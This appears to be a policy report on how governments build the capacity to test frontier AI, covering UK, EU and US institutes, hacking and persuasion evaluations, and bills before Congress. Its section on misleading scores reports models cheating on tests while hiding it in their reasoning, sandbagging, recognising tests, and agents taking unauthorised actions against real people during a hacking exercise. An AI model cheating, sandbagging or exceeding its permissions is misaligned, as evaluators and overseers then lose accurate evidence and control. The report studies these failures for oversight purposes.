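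The UK institute hired more than 100 technical staff without having any legal powers. This is evidence against the argument, which some supporters of regulation would make, that expertise comes only with powers because nobody hires testers for a body that cannot act on their findings. It is more plausible that a fixed legal date makes a government hurry. The Commission advertised its 40 posts in July 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) reports that by 2 August the Commission had appointed its lead scientific adviser and the scientific panel had held its first meeting. However, the alarm over Mythos and the summer's hacking incidents could also have caused the rush, so the legal date may be only part of the reason.

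Testers can be ready in about a year and laws take much longer, so a government that starts both at once will normally have expertise before it has powers. Waiting for the expertise before drafting the law only delays the powers. The UK institute published its first test in May 2024. If ministers had waited until then to propose a law, and had taken as long as the EU, the powers would begin in August 2029. Even at the quicker pace of 32 months, they would begin in January 2027.

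The EU started both in good time, but its Office used the time to write rules instead of learning to test models. Christoph uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a guide to what happens next. The Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers under that law. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously. However, the team behind those cases was larger than the Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

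The AI Office has neither advantage, so companies will take its letters seriously only if they expect it to check their answers. Its first evaluation under Article 92 will therefore matter more than its first fine. The Office has had the legal right to carry out evaluations since August, and it now needs enough testers and a Commission willing to risk a dispute with Washington.

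## Learning to test frontier models

A government that has hired researchers and gained access to an unreleased model still has to learn how to test it. It can buy some of what it needs, such as software, test questions and human experts to compare the model with. Other abilities, such as getting a model to perform at its best, come only with practice. Testers also have to keep up with the models. In February 2026, the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The strongest models since then have exceeded that trend.

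### Six parts of testing skill

AISI's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how the institute designs its tests. The table divides the work into six parts and adds a judgement about how much of each a government can buy.

| Part | What testers do | Can a government buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harm | Work out which abilities could lead to real damage | Partly, but some of the evidence is secret |
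| Building tasks | Write problems with checkable answers that models have not seen | Mostly |
| Drawing out full ability | Find the prompts, tools and budget that get the best performance | Very little, because models differ |
| Comparing with people | Give human experts the same tasks | Yes |
| Handling chance | Repeat runs and calculate the uncertainty | The software, yes |
| Reporting limits | Explain what the results leave open | No |

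Testers begin with a harm and work out how a model could contribute to it, which AISI calls risk modelling. If the worry is that a beginner could attack a power station with a model's help, the test questions should sound like a beginner's. The tasks should also cover every kind of help the model could give, because AISI found that a model's hacking ability varies greatly from one area to another. Detailed risk modelling often needs secret information about attackers, which intelligence agencies have and contractors usually lack.

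A good task has an answer that a program can check. In hacking challenges, for example, the model has to find a hidden string of characters. Science questions are harder to mark. For its 2024 tests, AISI asked open questions and tuned a second AI model to grade the replies. The grader passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human experts had judged wrong, but it was much less reliable on half-right answers. Its agreement with people scored 0.52, compared with 0.8 between two human graders. The results were therefore good evidence of whether a model knew the material, but weak evidence of small differences between models.

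Testers try to find a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. They try different prompts and connect the model to software that lets it use tools. They also need a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can look like inability. When the British and Americans tested OpenAI's o1, the model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and NIST reports that the testers adapted their software to deal with this. Without those changes, the test would have underestimated the model.

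The UK institute became competent at elicitation quickly. In 2024 its software scored 25% on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants, when the best system scored 32% and the next best 24%. But what testers learn about elicitation can go out of date. Until recently, according to the institute, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its results, because most models got stuck early. Newer models keep improving with more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates on seven benchmarks rose by up to 25% with larger token budgets. Testers who still assumed that extra tokens rarely help would underestimate both the newest models and the speed of progress.

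Evaluators need human scores to interpret a model's score. According to AISI, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology on the institute's question sets. A model that scored 45% on both would be slightly worse than the experts in chemistry and better in biology, though its score would look mediocre without that comparison. Experts are expensive, since in the 2024 tests each could take up to an hour per question, but any government with money can hire them.

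Models can give a different answer each time, so testers have to repeat each task and decide how to count the results. In 2024 the institute counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 30% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would score about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The institute's 2026 charts show average success rates instead, so the same model would score 30%. Comparing the two years' figures directly would understate how much models had improved.

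All this has to fit into the few weeks before a model's release, so the institute writes and approves its plan, including a draft of the report, before it receives the model. In 2024 it described three levels of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, the institute runs tests with more human effort, which take another one to two weeks. The deepest tests, with teams of experts and sometimes experiments on human volunteers, can take several more weeks. Testing a model at all three levels could easily take longer than the 30 days that President Trump's executive order on frontier models allows.

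### Results on a simulated company network

The UK institute made its hacking tests harder as the models improved. It began by asking models questions in a chat, then moved to hacking challenges, and by 2026 was using simulated networks. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

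Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack requires many in sequence. The institute first tried to measure that with "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation in which the model tries to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the institute's data, describes the steps as falling into nine milestones. By counting milestones, testers can see how close a model came even when every attempt fails.

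In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six, according to AISI.

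Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close in ability. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of six to three or larger would occur by chance more than a third of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site, provides better evidence that the newer version is more capable. The April version got stuck on the ordinary office systems and could not finish it, but the newer one succeeded in three of ten attempts.

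AISI's account of the limits of its tests is a good example for other testers. Its simulated networks have no defenders, and the model being tested starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ministers who read only that an AI model had taken over a corporate network could easily draw a stronger conclusion.

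### Testing persuasion against champion debaters

Testing persuasion mostly requires experiments on people, because no program can check whether a message has changed someone's mind. The institute published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by researchers at the institute and Oxford, then compared AI with better human persuaders than the usual paid online volunteers.

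The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted for the policy positions they expected to argue best. The researchers paid them £30 an hour for an average of eight hours' preparation, and bonuses averaging about £159 each on top of a prize pool. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

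The whole interval lies well above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the AI's lead. The design also favoured the humans, who chose the topics and had time to prepare. But champion debaters train to persuade judges by speaking, and the study used written conversations, where a model can produce facts faster than anyone can type. The result is strong evidence about online chats but much weaker evidence about conversations in person.

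The study also relied on a skill that a government can buy fairly cheaply. Preparation and bonuses for the debaters came to about £22,000 (56 × £399), before prizes. Designing the experiment so that its result would be convincing was probably harder.

### American and European tests

The US centre's published tests began with the two joint reports of late 2024. In the first, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) measured how access to tools affected the model's biology scores, and what happened when it could decline to answer. Both are sensible ways to check whether a test brings out a model's full ability. In the second, on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks created by the American non-profit FutureHouse. Both reports list unfinished work.

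The o1 test compared the model with four others. NIST cautioned that these comparisons were meant only to show relative improvement. They could show that o1 was better at a task than GPT-4o, but not whether either model could help someone cause serious harm. Determining that requires a comparison with humans or a threshold set in advance.

The centre then turned to models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its staff also wrote publicly about testing methods, including a post by Hamin and Edelman on cheating. The centre's public record is smaller than Britain's, which is unsurprising given its budget of $10 million a year.

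Another NIST programme could help with the problem of models having seen the questions before. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

The EU AI Office plans to buy much of its testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including work on chemical, biological and cyber risks. Contractors can write tasks, recruit human experts and run the tests, while the part-time members of the Office's scientific panel are better suited to choosing which harms to test for and criticising the results.

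The Office's own staff still have to judge whether a contractor's tests brought out a model's full abilities. A low score might mean that the model is safe, or that the contractor gave it too few tokens. The Office could check by requiring contractors to hand over their software and the full record of each run, so that officials can repeat a sample with more tokens. This takes a few good engineers, whom the safety unit may have.

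The Office also needs more certainty than the UK institute, which can publish a result of three in ten and explain the uncertainty. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model because of that result, the company's lawyers could point out that the true rate might be 7%. The EU should therefore expect to pay for many more runs per test, and for documentation that would stand up in court.

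### How quickly a test expires

The UK's AISI measures hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons had been doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months.

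If a team took a year to build a suite of tests, the horizon would double about 2.6 times in that time (12 months ÷ 4.7 months per doubling), growing about sixfold.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.6 | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates them | 4.2 months | 2.9 | 7.2 times |

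Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either of the institute's trends predicted, so the table may understate the problem. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Testers who want a suite to stay useful for a year after they finish it have to plan for two years of progress, or about 34-fold growth in task length at the February rate. A team that started when models could handle one-hour tasks would need tasks that take a human expert 34 hours. At the November rate, eight-hour tasks would have been enough.

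Comparing models with people takes much more time when the tasks are longer. Timing three experts on each of ten 34-hour tasks would take 1,020 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work. The UK institute has already reduced this work by timing people on just over a third of its tasks and relying on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the six longest tasks.

These gaps make the time horizons less certain than the doubling times. If the experts overestimated every task by the same proportion, the horizon would be wrong but its growth rate would be unchanged. The growth rate would be too high only if they overestimated long tasks more than short ones. The trend also rests on a handful of models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate covers only hacking, and tests in chemistry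 or biology may become outdated at a different speed.

The institute now has to limit models to 2.5 million tokens when it tests them. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often on its shorter hacking tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but the figures are lower than what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

According to AISI, recent models that anyone can download match the hacking ability that the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If a team spends a year building tests for the abilities of today's frontier models, freely available models will probably have those abilities before the tests are ready.

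### Misleading scores and unsafe tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post by the UK's AISI, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. More capable models didn't cheat more often. Asking the models about their cheating was little use, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

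AISI checks the records of its published tests by hand, which takes time, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected the results. Cheating can ruin a test, and AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. It might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it is being observed would pass them.

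Some evidence suggests that models can pick up clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment. According to AISI, the agent worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff despite precautions. This shows that a test environment can contain clues that it is a test, but not that the agent would have changed its behaviour as a result. The institute has also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and The Star reports that it is studying whether models recognise tests and adapt to them.

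The most serious testing failure so far was in containment. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August. Staff shut down the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. The investigation found no evidence that the agents' actions caused harm.

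No model broke out of its closed environment. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, because both steps help to reveal a model's full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. The institute had no system for monitoring these tests live, and a general security alert revealed the incident.

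AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Safety precautions, like test questions, can therefore become outdated. The institute is now restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and checking that its tasks have a legitimate solution. These changes should make tests safer, but they will also add work to each one. The incident is a warning to newer bodies because the UK institute made this mistake even though it had already published its own toolkit for running tests safely.

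### Do tools and experience shorten the work?

One argument for building capacity steadily is that the hardest part comes at the start. Once a team has good software and experienced staff, each new round of tests should take less time. The testing software Inspect supports this argument. It now comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and its contributors rose from over 50 in November 2024 to more than 240 by June 2026. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, partly to avoid duplicating work.

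In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the rest of its technical system, which it had spent two years building. The guide explains, for example, how to run untrusted code and host very large models. A government starting today can copy much of that system and may save a year or more of engineering.

But better software mainly speeds up running tests. It helps less with writing longer tasks, finding human experts to compare with, or checking for cheating, all of which take more work as models improve. A government that starts late can use Inspect's public collection of tests to practise and to check its set-up, but it still needs private tasks for its main results.

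The number of models tested does not suggest that testing is getting faster. The UK institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By December 2025, about 13 months later, it had evaluated more than 30 in total. Unless the true total was well above 30, it tested roughly as many models in the second period as in the first, despite having many more technical staff. The comparison is rough because the institute may have counted differently each time and its later tests were much more demanding. A team that does deeper tests at the same pace has become more productive, but it has used the gain to keep up with the models.

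Experience probably matters more than software. The institute has moved through three kinds of hacking test in about three years, and each time the same organisation could see where the previous kind had failed. It was already planning test networks with active defenders when Mythos Preview first completed "The Last Ones". A new contractor could have bought the same tools, but would have been much less likely to know to add defenders next.

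Even the institute is unsure that this will be enough. It wrote in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A testing body with good tools and a stable staff can renew its tests about once a year. If it stops for a year, it will still have its software, but its tests will be about two and a half doublings out of date.

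## The US centre under two administrations

The US centre has always been part of NIST, and its yearly appropriation has stayed at $10 million. Almost everything else about it has depended on the administration in power. Since January 2025 the administration has renamed the centre twice and rewritten its mission, and the centre has lost two directors within three months. In the summer of 2026 it could still help to test a new model within a week of its release. But if press reports are right, it could no longer freely publish much of what it found, and by the autumn its senior staff were answering to White House officials.

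### From safety to standards

The centre took its first tasks from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. That year her staff tested models with the British and wrote draft guidance, which NIST published, to help developers assess and reduce the risks of their models. None of this work was based on a statute.

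*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in the first week of his second term because he saw it as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department kept the centre going, and in February 2025 the centre announced a research partnership with Scale AI, which builds tests of AI models. But the department did not set out a new purpose for the centre until June.

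Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then removed the word "safety" from the centre's name. In a Commerce Department statement on the change, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He wanted the centre to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. The centre would still test American models under voluntary agreements.

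The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It did not mention AI systems that act against their operators' instructions, which became a major worry in 2026. The centre worked on the problem anyway. Under its newest name, it issued practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation, according to NIST. The 2025 mission therefore restricted the testers less than Lutnick's language suggested.

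The centre's workload grew while its appropriation stayed the same. By spring 2026 it had evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, evaluate AI models before purchase. NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a report on monitoring AI systems already in use. The budget probably pays for fewer than 30 people, so each job takes staff away from the others.

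The centre "has experienced departures", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), but it is unclear how many. Federal salaries make it hard to replace the staff who left. The America First Policy Institute notes that pay on the main federal scale stops at $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits from AI companies may also have to sell most of their shares.

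### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. Anonymous sources said the White House had forced him out because of his time at Anthropic, according to an extract from *The Washington Post* in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on* (2026).

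*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account. Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose someone else, and an official said it had "decided to move in a different direction". This does not contradict the *Post*, because the official gave no reason for the change.

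The *Post*'s explanation is plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But Burns's career was public knowledge, so the Commerce Department had probably hired him without making sure the White House agreed.

Chris Fall, his successor, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk. But unlike Burns, he had not come from a company that builds frontier models. Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason and promised a new director "in the coming weeks" (Quartz, 2026).

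A department official later indicated that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's post was interim, according to ExecutiveGov. That is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, in which a department spokesman called him "the next Director" and did not describe the post as temporary. Even if the official was right, the department did not find a permanent head in the three months it had.

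Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head, MeriTalk reported. He had joined NIST only in June. Almost 16 weeks after Fall resigned, the centre still had no permanent director. That year, NIST was asking Congress for money to create 34 posts. A permanent director would normally argue for that money, recruit the staff and deal with the AI companies.

### The reported order to stop publishing

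In June 2026 the press reported that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about this on 26 June to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy (Budd 2026). He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June and referred to "reports" of an order, so his letter does not independently confirm that there was one.

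Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. He also noted that the centre had warned American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek. He supported the NSA's part in testing and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", so he accepted that some results should stay secret.

After his letter, the centre did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The centre finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and published it on 17 July.

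Six days later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. They updated the assessment on 12 August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in web-browser software, it never gained full control of its target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

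The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. Both July reports covered Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison, so any order probably applied to findings about American models. Alternatively, the White House may have relaxed a general ban after Budd's letter. But members of Congress were still asking in August why reports had stopped, which fits a narrower ban better.

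Security is a reasonable argument for such a ban, since a detailed account of what an unreleased model can attack might help an attacker. The case for publishing nothing is much weaker, given that the UK institute published results on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the same year and named the models.

The US centre's testers probably still had good access to American models. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes ran American models with their safeguards switched off, which requires the developers' help. Either institute could have arranged that, so it is only moderate evidence of the US centre's access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra to the federal review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns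 about*.

The rules for those reviews are also secret. The White House finished its testing framework by early August but had not published it by mid-September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say which companies took part. The centre may be testing more models than ever, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

### DualChem

Changes in leadership seem to have disrupted long projects with outside partners least. In late October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first test from its partnership with the centre. This was about 20 months after the partnership was announced, and by then the centre had changed its name twice and lost two directors. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

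DualChem deliberately asks realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon, whereas earlier tests asked for obviously harmful help. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

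Scale also wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. A proper test would give novices chemistry problems and compare those who had a model's help with those who did not.

DualChem is good evidence that the centre can still produce new tests. It is weaker evidence of the centre's freedom to publish, because Scale released the test, though it has kept the questions private. A company can also finish a test with its own staff while its government partner is short of people. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field. That is partly a sales pitch, and the centre would still need its own experts to judge the results.

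### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, the source was a White House official, who blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal, so the White House may have been more involved in running the centre even before the reported publication ban.

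A few days before that report, Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew whether his job included reviewing models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

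The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

These accounts, from two people still serving and two who had left, agree that the White House was taking more control, so something probably changed. It is unclear from them whether anyone has moved office or only started reporting to a different person. If three senior officials did leave a staff of fewer than 30, the centre would lose more than a tenth of its people and probably a much larger share of its experience.

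| Event in 2026 | On the record | Press reports and unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | The department named Fall as director | The White House forced Burns out over his work at Anthropic |
| Publication ban, June | Budd asked the White House to allow publication; the centre later published on Chinese models | The order itself |
| Fall's resignation, July | The department confirmed it and gave no reason | The post was interim from the start |
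| Move to the White House, October | Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials of the centre report to the White House |

### Political control or a stronger patron?

Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could do such work. Officials could also use findings against a company that has fallen out of favour. In June Adam Thierer, an analyst at a libertarian think tank, said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

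Thierer spoke just after the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. According to Hendrix, the company said the government believed it had found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risk. A published test by a body that both sides trusted could have shown who was right. If companies come to see the centre as an arm of the White House, its tests will be much less useful in such disputes.

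The evidence points to control over which results are published. This can mislead the public, because readers see the weaknesses of Chinese models and learn little about American ones. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, and the July reports include findings that are awkward for the administration. GLM-5.2, for example, was potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models the centre had tested.

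Others told the Associated Press that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money from being near the president. Some evidence supports them. Kratsios told lawmakers in 2026 that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and the White House asked Congress for $27 million for it in 2027. Britain's taskforce grew quickly while its chair reported to the Prime Minister. Officials who can restrain a developer would also hear about a dangerous model sooner, so the government might act on tests more often.

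Both sides could turn out to be right, since a better-funded centre may publish less. The critics currently have the better evidence. Burns's removal is certain, the publishing restrictions are likely, and the extra money had not arrived by November. A new report on a named American model, or permanent staff in the 34 posts, would be good reason to view the arrangement more favourably.

### What would have protected the centre

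Advocates of an independent testing body usually want it to have a basis in statute, a head with a fixed term, funding for several years and a duty to publish. Each would have prevented only some of these events.

If a statute had set out the centre's tasks, Trump could not have removed their legal basis by rescinding Biden's order, and Lutnick could not have rewritten them in a press release. A statute that fixed the name would have prevented both renamings, though these did little harm to the testing. Burns could still have been dismissed, because a department can normally dismiss the head of one of its units, and officials could still have sent informal reports to the White House. A statute also doesn't guarantee that an office will stay open. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding, and left the law that created it in place.

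A fixed term would have helped Burns only if he had formally taken up the post. According to the *Post*, he had, so with a fixed term the White House would have needed a legal reason to dismiss him. The department said he was still joining, in which case his term might not have begun. The White House would also check candidates more carefully if it could not remove them later, and would probably have blocked Burns before his first day. A fixed term would not have stopped Fall from resigning. Congress would have to add a deadline for naming a successor to deal with the long vacancy.

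A fixed term for the centre's head might also be unconstitutional. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, from dismissal by the president. The head of a testing centre that cannot punish anyone has less power than the head of a regulator, so a fixed term might survive a challenge.

Multi-year funding would have prevented none of the events of 2026. Congress gave the centre the same amount throughout, so its budget cannot explain the changes of director or the silence about American models. Secure funding would have made it easier to take on new tasks and replace people who left. It helps a body that is trying to grow more than one whose purpose is disputed by those who control it.

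A duty to publish would have protected most directly against the reported order. Congress could, for example, require a summary of each test within 60 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a secret annex. The White House would presumably insist on a national security exemption and might use it often, but it would have to claim the exemption formally, so Congress would not have to learn about a halt from newspapers.

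While access is voluntary, such a duty may lead a developer to refuse a test because a bad result would become public. A smaller duty, requiring the centre to publish only the name of each model it had tested and the date, would avoid most of this problem. The reviews under the secret framework do not currently provide even that information. Of the four protections, a statute that includes this smaller duty would have done the most good with the fewest drawbacks.

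### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to establish the centre in law, and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill on 26 February 2026 that would do so at NIST. According to Congress.wiki, an unofficial summary site, the bill would also extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts until 2035 and require reports and audits by an inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Testing would remain voluntary. The bill had shown no progress since Young introduced it. The audits would have given Congress a regular account of the centre's work, though they would not have stopped a ban on publishing.

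In the House, Jay Obernolte wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, and a bill he co-wrote would give it $100 million a year. He and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate the largest developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting that bill and may go ahead without him. If the two fall out over rules for companies, a law for the centre could lose one of its few bipartisan partnerships.

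The American AI Security Act would instead give the main testing job to the NSA. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

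This bill would give the American government binding powers for the first time, but it could leave the centre with less to do. The Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would run the reviews, including those on chemical and biological weapons. The NSA would need help with the chemistry and biology, and the centre's work on DualChem would be useful there. Sponsors could protect that work by writing the centre's role into the bill.

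The elections of 3 November changed the odds for all these proposals. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so Democrats alone cannot enact a statute for the centre.

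Republican support is easier to find for a statute on the centre than for rules on companies. Young, Obernolte and Budd have all defended the centre or its work. The America First Policy Institute argues that a statute would stop a future administration from imposing its own agenda on the centre. That argument should appeal to Republicans who expect their party to lose the White House eventually. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

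## The Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to its closure and after

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research body that worked only for the US Congress, had several of the protections that supporters of the US centre now want. Congress established it by law in October 1972, gave its director a term of up to six years and put members of both parties in charge. OTA received its first funding in fiscal 1974 and produced about 750 publications. It closed on 29 September 1995 after Congress stopped funding it.

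In fiscal 1995 OTA had $21.3 million and could employ up to 143 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Accounts that give about $22 million do not subtract the $0.7 million that Congress took back. The budget was worth $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Assuming prices have risen by roughly 27% since then, that is about $42 million today, or roughly four times the US centre's yearly appropriation.

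### How an assessment worked

Congress created the office because its members depended on the executive branch for technical facts. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies" (Kunkle 1995, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*). The original bill would have let the president appoint four members of the office's board. The House rewrote it so that only members of Congress could be voting members of the board, and passed it 256 to 118. Democrats were strongly in favour, while Republicans split 76 to 79.

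The final law gave the board six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber. The office could start a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director proposed one after consulting the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member.

OTA's staff gathered other people's findings. They hired contractors, convened panels of outside experts and interested groups, and sent drafts to reviewers. Each report set out policy options with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and left the choice to Congress. An assessment generally took 18 months or longer.

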